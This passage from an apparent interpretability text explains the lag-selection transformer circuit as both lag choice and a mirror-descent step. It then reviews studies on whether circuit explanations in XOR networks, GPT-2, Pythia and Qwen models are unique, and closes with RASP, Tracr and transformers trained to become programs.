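Training can produce different circuits for the same task, but the lag-selection circuit is one computation that researchers have described in two ways. In 2025, D'Angelo and colleagues described its three layers as a way to choose a lag. In 2026, D'Angelo and Flammarion reached the same formula from a related task and described it as one step of mirror descent, an optimisation method that suits probabilities.

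### A new lag for every token

In the 2025 task, one hidden lag applies to a whole sequence. D'Angelo and Flammarion instead give each sequence a set of mixture weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$, which add up to one. For every token, the generating process draws a lag with these probabilities, then draws the token from the row of the transition matrix $P$ that belongs to the token at that lag. The next token's probabilities are therefore a weighted average:

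$$\Pr(X_i=x \mid X_1,\dots,X_{i-1}) = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\theta_k\,P(X_{i-k},x).$$

This is a mixture transition distribution, which Adrian Raftery introduced in 1985. With five tokens and four lags, it has 23 free parameters, compared with 2,500 for an unrestricted chain of order 4. The matrix $P$ is the same in every sequence, as in the 2025 task, but the mixture weights vary, with all possible sets equally likely. The model has to estimate the weights from the context, which doesn't show which lag produced each token. If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, the sequence is one from the 2025 task.

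The change matters for the sequence A B A B A B, with lags 1 and 2 and the matrix in which A follows A with probability 0.9 and B follows B with probability 0.8. When a single lag was assumed to generate the whole sequence, lag 2 had a Bayesian weight of 0.999. Now the model must estimate how *often* the process uses lag 2, and the four useful tokens are too few to determine this. A process with $\theta_2=0.7$ would use lag 2 four times in a row 24 per cent of the time.

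### Why the Bayesian answer has no simple formula

The best prediction replaces each $\theta_k$ with its posterior mean, which is its average value given the sequence. If the lags were visible, this mean would be easy to compute. It would be $(n_k+1)/(N+m)$ for a lag $k$ that produced $n_k$ of the $N$ useful tokens, the same add-one rule as for counting pairs. With $m = 2$, a lag that produced four out of four tokens would get $5/6$, or about 0.83.

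D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that when the lags are hidden, the posterior is a mixture of $m^N$ Dirichlet distributions (a standard family of distributions over sets of probabilities), one for each way of assigning lags to tokens. The posterior mean keeps its add-one form, but the count $n_k$ becomes an expected count over all assignments.

In the example, each useful A has probability $0.2+0.7\,\theta_2$ and each useful B has probability $0.1+0.7\,\theta_2$. The likelihood is therefore $(0.2+0.7\,\theta_2)^2(0.1+0.7\,\theta_2)^2$. The average of $\theta_2$ weighted by this likelihood is 0.80, which corresponds to an expected count of 3.79 out of four. The likelihood is highest at $\theta_2=1$, so the maximum likelihood estimate puts all the weight on lag 2.

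With four lags and 60 useful tokens, there are about $10^{36}$ assignments. D'Angelo and Flammarion call the posterior mean intractable, which is a little too strong, because all assignments with the same count for each lag share one Dirichlet distribution. Grouping them leaves 39,711 distributions, which a computer can handle. For the longest sequences in the experiments, though, the number is about 1.3 billion, and there is no short formula that a few attention layers could compute. The researchers estimated the posterior mean by Gibbs sampling, which alternates between sampling lags given the weights and weights given the lags.

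### The first step of mirror descent

A cheaper approach is to start with equal weights and improve them using the gradient of the log-likelihood $\ell$. Ordinary gradient ascent adds a multiple of the gradient, which can make some weights negative. Mirror descent instead keeps the new weights close to the old ones, as measured by the KL divergence. From the current weights $\theta^{(s)}$, it moves to the probabilities that maximise

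$$\eta\sum_k \theta_k\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta_k}\bigl(\theta^{(s)}\bigr) \;-\; \sum_k\theta_k\log\frac{\theta_k}{\theta^{(s)}_k},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At the maximum, $\log(\theta_k/\theta^{(s)}_k)$ equals $\eta$ times the gradient, plus a constant that makes the weights add up to one. The update is therefore multiplicative:

$$\theta^{(s+1)}_k = \frac{\theta^{(s)}_k\exp\bigl(\eta\,\partial\ell/\partial\theta_k\bigr)}{\sum_h\theta^{(s)}_h\exp\bigl(\eta\,\partial\ell/\partial\theta_h\bigr)}, \qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\theta_k}=\sum_{i=m+1}^{T}\frac{P(X_{i-k},X_i)}{\sum_h\theta_h P(X_{i-h},X_i)} .$$

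At the start, every $\theta_h$ is $1/m$. Each term of the gradient then becomes $m\,\tilde p_{i,k}$, where $\tilde p_{i,k}$ is the normalized transition probability from the 2025 circuit. The equal starting weights cancel, and the first step is a softmax of summed scores:

$$\hat\theta_k = \frac{\exp\bigl(\eta\, m\sum_i\tilde p_{i,k}\bigr)}{\sum_h\exp\bigl(\eta\, m\sum_i\tilde p_{i,h}\bigr)} .$$

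For A B A B A B, the sums are 3.41 for lag 2 and 0.59 for lag 1. With $\eta=1/3$, the exponents differ by 1.89, and lag 2 gets a weight of 0.87.

| Estimate | Weight of lag 2 | Probability that A comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior mean | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| One step at rate 1/3 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 0.90 |

The single step is closer to the Bayesian answer than maximum likelihood is, but it is still overconfident. Its weight for lag 2 is higher than 0.83, which would be the correct weight even if lag 2 were known to have produced all four tokens.

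### One head per layer

D'Angelo and Flammarion's transformer needs only one head per layer because it uses relative positions, which give each lag its own storage slot. Its input vectors contain only the token. Each head has one table that adjusts its attention scores by distance and another that can attach a vector for that distance to what it copies.

**Layer 1** computes the normalized transition probabilities as in the 2025 circuit, except that the head finds the candidate tokens with its distance table. When the head copies from distance $k$, it also copies a one-hot vector with a 1 in slot $k$. The weighted average therefore has the lag-1 score in slot 1, the lag-2 score in slot 2, and so on. At position 6 in the example, the slots hold 0.111 and 0.889.

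**Layer 2** uses a single head to average these slots over all useful tokens. At the end of the example, the averages are 0.146 and 0.854. The head excludes the first $m$ tokens by their distance from the last position, which works for only one sequence length. In a six-token sequence, position 6 correctly attends to positions 3 to 6, but position 5 would attend to positions 2 to 5, which wrongly includes position 2.

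**Layer 3** considers the $m$ candidate tokens for the next prediction. Its distance table selects slot 1 for the current token, slot 2 for the token before it, and so on, and multiplies the selected average by an adjustable number $\beta$. The softmax of these scores is the mirror-descent step if

$$\beta = \eta\, m\,(T-m),$$

which is $8/3$ in the example. The head attends to position 5 with weight 0.87 and to position 6 with weight 0.13, and the output matrix turns this mixture into a prediction of A with probability 0.81.

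The final vector has $8q+6m$ entries for $q$ possible tokens and $m$ lags, regardless of sequence length. With five possible tokens and three lags, that is 58 entries, whereas the 2025 construction needed 2,128 for sequences of 128 tokens.

### Two theorems about the learning rate

The first theorem compares the step with Bayesian estimation when the evidence is weak. Let $g_k$ be the gradient for lag $k$ at equal weights and $\bar g$ its average over the lags. To first order, the two estimates are

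$$\text{one step: } \frac1m+\frac{\eta}{m}(g_k-\bar g), \qquad \text{posterior mean: } \frac1m+\frac{1}{m(m+1)}(g_k-\bar g).$$

They agree when $\eta=1/(m+1)$, which is where the rate of 1/3 for two lags comes from. To derive the second expression, D'Angelo and Flammarion replace the log-likelihood with a straight-line approximation around equal weights. With one useful token the expression happens to be exact, but the agreement soon weakens as the pattern A B A B continues:

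| Useful tokens | Exact posterior mean for lag 2 | One step at rate 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.606 | 0.604 |
| 4 | 0.799 | 0.868 |
| 8 | 0.879 | 0.977 |

The gradient grows with the length of the sequence, so a fixed learning rate eventually puts all the weight on one lag, even when the process uses several. The second theorem bounds the curvature of the log-likelihood at equal weights, which gives a safe learning rate of at most $1/\bigl((T-m)m^2\bigr)$. This rate shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. In a transformer, the second layer produces this scaling because it averages the scores instead of adding them.

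The two theorems give quite different rates. For the six-token example, the safe limit is 1/16, less than a fifth of the rate that matches the Bayesian estimate for weak evidence. At 1/16, the step would give lag 2 a weight of only 0.59. The second theorem is therefore useful for working out how the rate should change with length, but not for choosing the rate itself.

Even a well-scaled single step doesn't approach the true mixture weights on long sequences. In the A and B chain, the average scores depend on how often the last two tokens differ, because the lags make different predictions only when those tokens differ. They differ about 30 per cent of the time when $\theta_2=0.8$ and 16 per cent of the time when $\theta_2=0.2$. If we tune $\beta$ so that the step correctly returns 0.8 in the first case, it returns 0.33 instead of 0.2 in the second, however long the sequence is.

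Further steps can correct this, because they recalculate the gradient at the new weights. But repeated steps lead to the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is overconfident on short sequences. In the six-token example, a second step at the same rate raises the weight of lag 2 from 0.87 to 0.96, further from the exact 0.80. D'Angelo and Flammarion found that on longer sequences a few steps came much closer to the Bayesian estimate than one step, and that running the method to convergence was worse than stopping early. They suggest that early stopping acts as regularisation (a restraint on extreme estimates), but they don't prove that it leads to the Bayesian estimate.

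### What the trained models learned

D'Angelo and Flammarion trained disentangled and standard three-layer models, with one head per layer, on five tokens and three, four or five lags. Sequence lengths ranged from 64 to 1,984 tokens. The loss was the squared error on the last token only. If the models predicted at every position, a single $\beta$ would have to work for contexts of very different lengths.

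Both kinds of model matched the accuracy of the construction and of the one-step formula. All of them came close to the Bayesian predictor on short sequences and fell behind it on long ones, as expected from a single step. The attention maps had high and low values in the same places as the construction's. For a model trained on 192-token sequences with four lags, the rows of the transition matrix recovered from the first layer had an average KL divergence of about 0.04 from the true rows.

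The shared shortfall on long sequences is better evidence than a match at the best possible accuracy would be, because many methods could reach that accuracy but fewer would miss it by the same amount. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate of the formula and the construction separately for each length, which makes a close match easier to obtain. They report no ablations or patching, so the evidence for each stage's role in the trained models comes from the maps and the first-layer weights.

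Five-layer disentangled models did better, with accuracy, averaged over three random starting points, close to that of two mirror-descent steps. D'Angelo and Flammarion emphasise that they are comparing performance and do not claim that the models carry out two steps. On long sequences, some models did better than the two-step formula, which suggests that they may use a different method.

It isn't obvious how five layers would take two steps. After the first step, the last position has a new estimate of the mixture weights, and the second step must use it to revise every earlier token's scores. But the last position has only the average of those scores, and the causal mask prevents the new estimate from reaching earlier positions. D'Angelo and Flammarion leave a multi-step construction to future work and suggest that later steps might reuse scores from earlier layers.

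### One formula with two descriptions

For lags 1 to $m$, replacing $\eta\,m$ with $\beta/(T-m)$ in the one-step formula gives exactly the weight formula of the 2025 circuit. The two constructions store the scores differently and need different numbers of heads, but either description could fit either set of weights.

| Part of the formula | As choosing a lag | As a step of mirror descent |
|---|---|---|
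| $\tilde p_{i,k}$ | How well lag $k$ explains token $i$ | Probability that lag $k$ produced token $i$, given equal weights |
| Average over tokens | Evidence for lag $k$ | Gradient of the log-likelihood, up to a constant factor |
| $\beta$ | Sharpness of the choice | Rescaled learning rate |
| Result | Attention to the candidate at lag $k$ | New estimate of $\theta_k$ |

Patching a three-layer model can't distinguish between these descriptions, because they assign the same numbers to every stage and so predict the same result for every intervention. An experiment could still refute both, for example by showing that the third layer doesn't use the scores.

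The size of $\beta$ gives some reason to describe the model as "choosing a lag" in the 2025 task and "estimating weights" in the 2026 task. D'Angelo and colleagues found that models trained on the 2025 task learned large values of $\beta$ and put nearly all their attention on one candidate. In the 2026 task, several lags are usually in use, so a good model has to spread its attention. "Estimating weights" describes the result here, but it doesn't imply that the model reached the result by optimisation.

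Other methods give similar numbers. Helmbold, Schapire and colleagues studied the same estimation problem, with known distributions and unknown mixture weights, in *A Comparison of New and Old Algorithms for A Mixture Estimation Problem* (1995). They derived several methods by rewarding an increase in likelihood and penalising distance from the old weights. Measuring distance by the KL divergence gives the multiplicative update, which they called exponentiated gradient. With a learning rate of 1, a quadratic approximation to the KL divergence gives expectation–maximisation (EM), the standard statistical method for such problems. In their experiments, the two updates usually approximated each other well.

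Starting from equal weights, the first EM step sets each lag's weight to its average normalized transition probability. For A B A B A B, this gives lag 2 a weight of 0.85, while mirror descent at the equivalent rate gives 0.80. D'Angelo and Flammarion describe EM but don't compare its first step with their trained models. EM uses the averages directly, while mirror descent exponentiates them. But an attention head exponentiates its scores whatever it computes, so the exponential form is weak evidence that training found an optimisation method. The $1/T$ scaling is also weak evidence, because any head that averages over the context produces it.

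Adding layers does not clearly distinguish an optimisation method from a completed choice, because differences between the tasks alone could explain the results. An optimisation method can use extra layers to take further steps, while a completed choice leaves nothing more to do. D'Angelo and colleagues saw no gain from a fourth or fifth layer in the 2025 task, whereas five layers did help in 2026. But when one lag governs the whole sequence, further steps only sharpen a choice that a large $\beta$ has already made, and when several lags are in use, any method that improves the estimate of their weights will help.

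The values inside a five-layer model would be more informative. A second mirror-descent step must weight each token's transition probabilities by the first estimate. In the six-token example, this raises the lag-2 score of each useful A from 0.82 to 0.97 and of each useful B from 0.89 to 0.98. Researchers could look for these revised scores, or their total, in the later layers. They could then replace the first estimate with one from another sequence and check whether the revised scores change by the amount calculated from the update. A positive result would favour an iterative method, but distinguishing mirror descent from EM would also require measuring how the final weights depend on the revised scores.

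*Attention as Natural Gradient*, a position paper, has already extended the optimisation description beyond this task to AI agents that infer an opponent's strategy from past moves, with types of opponent in place of lags. The paper treats each attention layer as an implicit step of belief updating. This goes further than D'Angelo and Flammarion's result, because their construction needs three layers, each doing different work, to carry out one step.

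Three-layer models could provide a test too, if researchers changed the training data. All the 2026 experiments treated the lags symmetrically, so equal starting weights were the natural choice. If sequences instead used lag 2 three quarters of the time on average, mirror descent starting from those averages would use them twice, first to score each token in the first layer and again to compute the final weights in the third. The lag-2 score of a useful A would then be 0.93. A circuit that scored the lags equally and added a preference for lag 2 only at the end would keep the score at 0.82. Researchers could tell from the first layer's distance table which of the two the model had learned.

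## Whether a circuit explanation is unique (2025–2026)

The lag-selection circuit can be described as "choosing a lag" or as "taking a step of mirror descent", and no intervention can distinguish the two descriptions. This ambiguity is fairly harmless because both assign the same numbers to every stage. It is a bigger problem if two explanations disagree about what happens inside a network and both still pass the tests.

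Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the data leave only one possible value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied the idea to circuits. An explanation is identifiable if the accepted tests leave only one candidate, which involves three questions:

- Does only one circuit reproduce the behaviour?
- Does a given circuit have only one interpretation?
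- Does only one algorithm fit the network, and in only one place?

Several different circuits can reproduce a behaviour and still share one interpretation. For example, when five identical heads vote on an output, ten different three-head circuits reproduce the behaviour, and all ten have the same interpretation.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could try every candidate explanation. The networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and no attention, and they computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every sub-network on its own and, for each one that made no mistakes, looked for every way of reading its neurons as logic gates. They also worked in reverse, starting from a formula for XOR and searching for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps when the researchers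 swapped values between inputs.

| Question | Candidates that passed in one XOR network |
|---|---|
| Which circuit? | 85 |
| Which interpretation? | 536 per circuit on average, 45,543 in all |
| Which algorithm, and where? | 159 placements, for the only two formulas tried |

The first count is somewhat inflated because a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a new circuit. The other two are harder to dismiss.

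For a second XOR network, the researchers list all 24 readings of a single circuit. Call its neurons P and Q in the first hidden layer and R and S in the second. The listed thresholds imply that P is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are. Someone who wants to read P as a gate has to draw a line somewhere. With the line at −0.003, P is on unless both inputs are 1 (NAND). With the line at 0.321, P is on only when both inputs are 0 (NOR). Q offers the same choice. Three of the 24 readings are:

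| Reading | P | Q | R | S | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NAND | NOR | P implies Q | P or Q | not R |
| 7 | NAND | NOR | P implies Q | P and not Q | S |
| 13 | NOR | NAND | Q implies P | P or Q | not R |

All three give the right answers. For inputs 0 and 1 in reading 1, P is on and Q is off, so "P implies Q" is false and the output is 1. When the inputs are equal, the implication holds and the output is 0. In reading 7, S already computes XOR, and the output copies it. Reading 13 uses the same formula as reading 1 but swaps P and Q.

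These readings passed a consistency test, which checks that the gates match the activations on ordinary inputs. Interventions could distinguish between these readings. For instance, if S were given its value from another input, the output should change accordingly under reading 7 but stay the same under reading 1.

In this network, the swap test ruled out all but four of 56 formulas, leaving 12 placements between them. All 12 put the check for "both inputs are 1" on Q, which fits reading 13 and contradicts reading 1. All four formulas amount to "at least one, but not both". Two of them are the same formula with every gate negated, and the other two repeat one of its checks. The comparison with the 24 readings is loose, because the swaps took place in the whole network, while the readings describe one circuit in isolation. In the first network, the same test left 159 placements.

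As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates, so spare capacity probably accounts for part of the variety.

### Two circuits in GPT-2 with little in common

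A language model has too many possible circuits to test them all, so Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for circuits that overlap as little as possible. They did this for several tasks, including the indirect-object task. Their method switches each of about 32,500 connections on or off. It rewards sets of connections that are small, solve the task with every other connection set to zero, and break the task when removed. It also penalizes reusing connections from circuits it has already found.

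Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, chose the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, which is 4.1 per cent of the connections in the two circuits combined and about twice what two random sets of these sizes would share. On the other tasks, two successful circuits overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several separate mechanisms are active during normal operation. But when they removed the smaller circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, even though the larger circuit lost only the 96 connections that the two share. The larger circuit therefore cannot take over when the smaller one is removed, either because it needs some of the shared connections or because the rest of the model interferes with it.

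The researchers also found that only 11 connections appeared in every circuit from twenty searches, which had an average accuracy of 99.6 per cent. Three of these 11 were enough for 86.7 per cent accuracy. These three form a single path from the token embedding through the first feed-forward layer to the values of one head in a late layer, and from there to the output.

This short path may pass the accuracy test simply by counting names. With no input to its queries and keys, the head should attend evenly to all positions. Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that this head lowers the logits of the names it attends to. The wrong name occurs twice, so its logit would fall about twice as much as the right name's. Counting names would be much cruder than the circuit Wang and colleagues described.

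Whether the three connections are essential depends on how one defines the task. Removing them from the circuits already found cut average accuracy to 52.3 per cent, and a search that excluded them found no circuit above 80 per cent. But when Chen and colleagues split the task by the order of the names, they found successful circuits for each order without the three connections.

They also offer a proof that accurate circuits with little overlap exist. It treats the effect of a circuit as the sum of its parts' separate effects and then counts. If there are far more circuits than distinguishable outputs, two very different circuits must have almost the same output. The condition is

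$$\frac{\binom{E}{s}}{K} > 1+V_\tau, \qquad K=\left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil+1\right)^{D},$$

where a circuit keeps $s$ of $E$ removable parts, no part changes any score by more than $B$, and $\delta$ is the tolerance. $D$ is the number of scores to match over all prompts, and $V_\tau$ bounds how many circuits overlap too much with a given one.

This condition is hard to meet. In the proof, GPT-2 small has 13 removable parts in each of its 12 layers, or 156 in all, which allows fewer than $2^{156}$ circuits. $K$ is at least $2^D$, so the condition fails once there are 156 scores to match, such as two names' logits on 78 prompts. Even where the condition holds, counting shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and their agreement with the full model is a separate assumption. The theorem therefore adds little to the evidence for low-overlap circuits in GPT-2, which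 is the pair that Chen and colleagues found.

### Is the variety superficial?

Two studies reach opposite conclusions about what such differences mean. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that circuits that looked different did the same job, whereas Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found circuits that apparently could not replace one another.

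Bayat Makou and colleagues studied literal copying in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each sequence had five random tokens, a target, ten distracting tokens and the same five again, and the model had to repeat the target. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. For each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, they extracted three circuits from every model, 75 in all. The extraction method, ACDC, goes through the connections one at a time and discards those whose replacement barely changes the output.

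Circuits from different bands overlapped almost as much as repeated extractions from the same band. In the largest model, the average overlap was 37 per cent between bands and 39 per cent within a band. In the smallest, it was 76 and 80 per cent.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions (the common core) and added those found in only one. If the additions were specialised, they should have helped mainly on their own band, but in the largest model they raised accuracy nearly as much on the other bands (73.3 percentage points) as on their own (75.6 points). In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the accuracy gap between the common core and the full circuits. Previous-token heads and heads with the attention pattern of an induction head were concentrated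 in the common core.

Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore think that the models have redundant routes, and that small differences in the data determine which routes ACDC keeps. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small four-layer transformers to copy from the context after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In the six models where ablation had confirmed separate routes, connections specific to one task did not help with the other.

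This control is reassuring, but copying and remembering are very different, so it doesn't show that the tests could distinguish two ways of copying, such as the K- and Q-composition versions of the induction head. Another of their tests swapped the vector at the final position between sequences from different bands. In the four larger models, the prediction followed the swapped vector at least 94 per cent of the time. But the swap worked best late in the network, where that vector may already hold the answer. If it does, the swap would carry the answer over regardless of how the model had computed it.

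Mahale kept GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task fixed and varied the analysis, including the discovery objective, ablation, corrupted inputs, evaluation metric, size threshold and prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 gave a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of its connections.

Mahale then compared which examples each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60 per cent of examples on average, but some agreement is inevitable. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

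$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each circuit is right. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mahale found a kappa of 0.015 and concluded, in reply to the Pythia study, that the circuits are not interchangeable.

Many of these circuits hardly work. In a third of the combinations, the selected circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 per cent depending on size. Circuits that are close to guessing will agree at about the level of chance, whatever their mechanisms. This can't fully explain the low agreement, since kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the most accurate sizes. But when a circuit is right 95 per cent of the time, kappa depends on a few hard examples, and two circuits with the same mechanism could easily fail on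 different ones.

The Pythia circuits may not be much better by this standard. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples. The circuits' average accuracies were 88 to 96 per cent, and two circuits that accurate would agree on 79 to 92 per cent even if their mistakes were unrelated. The two studies' results may differ little on example-by-example agreement. The conclusion of Bayat Makou and colleagues depends much more on the transfer test, which Mahale did not run.

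Three measurements would help to settle the matter, if researchers applied them to circuits of similar size and high accuracy from both studies:

| Measurement | If the variety is superficial | If the mechanisms differ |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, with the same prompts and the same ablation for every circuit | As high as for one circuit tested twice with different replacement values | Clearly lower |
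| Adding one circuit's distinctive connections to the shared core | Helps equally under the conditions that produced the other circuit | Helps mainly under its own conditions |
| Swapping an intermediate value, such as the record of the previous token | Changes the answer in the same way in both circuits | Changes it in only one, or in different ways |

The last would be the most direct, since it tests a step of the computation before the model has computed the answer. Mahale's planned replication on Pythia-160M uses the same name task, so it will show whether the result holds in another model but will not test the copying circuits.

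### When the tests themselves disagree

Researchers sometimes agree on the components but get opposite results. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) reported a clear case. Yavuz selected 12 feed-forward neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that had a large effect on its answers to two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the correct option's lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced the lead on ten new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons looked like part of the mechanism.

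Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, and the lead hardly changed. The activations were almost the same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model depends on this constant signal, so zeroing it does damage, but there is no sign that the neurons carry information about Paris or any other answer. Zeroing removes a component's whole output, while resampling it from other inputs disrupts only the part that varies between inputs. An explanation of how a model finds a particular answer usually depends on that varying part.

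In a related experiment, Yavuz gave three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying 12 neurons' values from the question "Who is the main character?" changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each 12-neuron group. Among the questions where the full group reversed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. This happened mostly when the model only slightly preferred the right answer to begin with. Some of the non-uniqueness may therefore come from testing only whether the answer changes, which is easy to achieve when the model is nearly undecided.

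The Pythia circuits are just as sensitive to the type of ablation. In the 410-million-parameter model, adding one band's connections to the core raised accuracy by 45 points when the rest of the model received resampled values, but by only 0.1 points when it received zeros, which left the circuit close to useless. Chen and colleagues require their circuits to work with zeros, so the two studies define a circuit differently.

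Many studies test a circuit with every outgoing connection of each selected component left on, including connections the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the common core's accuracy by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A list of heads can therefore look like a nearly complete explanation even when the selected connections do little on their own.

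### Equivalence at a higher level

One reply to all this is that rival explanations may be versions of the same explanation. The four XOR formulas support it, and so do small attention-only models, where anyone can work out exactly which differences matter. Take any invertible matrix $M$ and replace a head's query and key matrices by

$$W_Q' = M W_Q, \qquad W_K' = (M^{-1})^\top W_K .$$

Every entry of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ may change, but $W_Q'^\top W_K' = W_Q^\top W_K$, so the head attends exactly as before. Interpreting $W_Q$ alone could therefore produce endless different explanations of the same head. Elhage and colleagues instead interpreted the product, which stays the same.

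The lag-selection circuit allows larger changes. Its second-layer heads can divide the tokens among themselves in several ways, and two sets of third-layer weights give the same predictor. The explanation is still unique at the level of stages, because in all these versions the model scores each lag, averages the scores and copies a token.

The reply is less convincing for the two induction circuits. If an experimenter changes the record of the preceding token, only the K-composition circuit loses its match. A description that treats the two circuits as equivalent can't predict that result. Any two circuits that solve the same task are equivalent at a high enough level of description, so the description has to be detailed enough to predict the effects of the interventions that someone cares about.

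### Stricter criteria

Another reply is to set a stricter test for explanations. Suppose two heads in an attention-only model each add 3 to the correct token's logit, which would otherwise be 0, and the highest logit among the wrong tokens is 2. Either head alone gives the right answer, so three circuits pass an accuracy test: the first head, the second head, and both together. Only the circuit with both heads passes a test that requires matching the model's actual logit of 6.

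Chen and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 when they tried a different search method on the indirect-object task, with two objectives. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6 per cent when the circuits only had to get the task right, and by 34 per cent when they had to match the model's whole output distribution. The stricter objective removed much of the variety, but far from all of it.

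Méloux and colleagues doubt that a preference for small circuits would be enough to choose between explanations, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest borrowing more from causal abstraction, which would require researchers to account for all of the network's states and justify whatever they leave out. Small attention-only models suit this approach unusually well because their logits are an exact sum over paths when the attention maps are held fixed, so researchers can check what each omitted path contributes. Musat and colleagues went further by restricting their three-layer models so tightly that they knew every candidate circuit in advance.

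However, stricter criteria require more complicated explanations. Redwood Research had to make several additions to the textbook induction circuit before the circuit recovered most of the loss in a two-layer model. If a perfect match is required, the explanation eventually becomes the whole model, which is unique but explains little.

Access to every weight doesn't guarantee that researchers can interpret a model either. D'Angelo and colleagues could read all the weights of their models for five lags but still couldn't say how a second layer with too few heads stored the scores.

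### Usefulness without uniqueness

The least demanding reply is that an explanation only needs to be useful for something, such as predicting a model's behaviour or changing it. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and it seems right for many purposes. An engineer who wants to stop a model from copying can remove either of two necessary components without knowing whether removing a third would also have worked.

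It works less well when other people have to rely on the explanation. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour arises, with the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems in mind. The most common statement, from 41 per cent of combinations, was that the behaviour arises in many components, mostly in early layers. The next, from 28 per cent, was that it arises in a few components, mostly in late layers. Two auditors could therefore follow accepted methods and contradict each other. Standardising the metric, the most influential single choice, reduced the chance that two analyses would give different statements only from 73 to 59 per cent.

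Mahale proposes that anyone who files such a statement should list the defensible choices and report what share of them leads to the same statement, rather than asking regulators to decide which analysis is correct. That would at least show how much a conclusion depends on the analyst. However, the statements in this test came partly from circuits that barely did the task.

In small attention-only models, researchers can work out when the choice between explanations matters in practice. For example, a trained lag-selection model might average normalized transition probabilities, or it might add log-likelihoods. Both methods pick the right lag on long, ordinary sequences, so either explanation will do there. They can disagree on rare sequences where one token's very strong evidence for a lag conflicts with weaker evidence from several others, so predicting the model's behavior on those sequences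 requires knowing which method it uses.

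## Turning trained weights into programs and proofs

Attention maps and lists of heads are usually too vague to predict what a model will do on a rare sequence. For a stricter explanation, some researchers rewrite the model as a program that people can read and run, while others use what they know about the model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy.

### A programming language for attention

RASP, a small language from *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), has operations that roughly correspond to the parts of a transformer. As *Tracr* (2023) explains, a program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions. Elementwise operations change each entry separately, as a feed-forward layer does. `select` compares every pair of positions and marks each pair true or false, and `aggregate` then averages a variable over the positions marked true. Together, these two operations correspond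 to an attention head.

An induction head takes two such pairs of operations. The second `select` searches the tokens that the first `aggregate` stored, so the program needs two layers.

Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. Recovering a program from trained weights is much harder, because trained weights don't usually follow the compiler's conventions.

### Models trained to become programs

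*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) avoided this problem by training only models that a fixed procedure can convert into Python. Each head reads one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values. A learned table pairs every query value with a single key value. The head copies the value variable from the nearest matching position, or from the start token if there is no match. It then appends the result to the residual stream as a new variable, as in the disentangled transformer.

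Gradient descent can't adjust all-or-nothing choices, so during training the model assigns a probability to each option. A temperature setting gradually pushes these probabilities towards zero or one. After training, the researchers keep the most likely option for each choice and convert the resulting discrete model into code that computes exactly the same thing.

They tried this on sequences of alternating letters and numbers, such as a1b2b2a, where the model must give the number that followed the last letter when it appeared earlier. A model with two layers of one head each learned an induction head and made no mistakes on the test set. Its code shows that at position 9, the first head copies from position 0 instead of position 8. This is harmless because position 9 can only hold a letter, and the second head uses only the records stored at numbers.

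The programs scored above 99 per cent on five of seven other short tasks, but only 76 per cent on listing tokens by frequency. On longer inputs they fell further behind standard transformers, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training method, since they could write correct programs by hand for many of these tasks. The learned programs were also sometimes hard to follow. One for sorting had about 300 lines and relied partly on rules of thumb, such as favouring a 1 near the start of the answer if the input contained a 1. *Weights to Code* (2026) presents the Discrete Transformer, a later architecture with the same aim.

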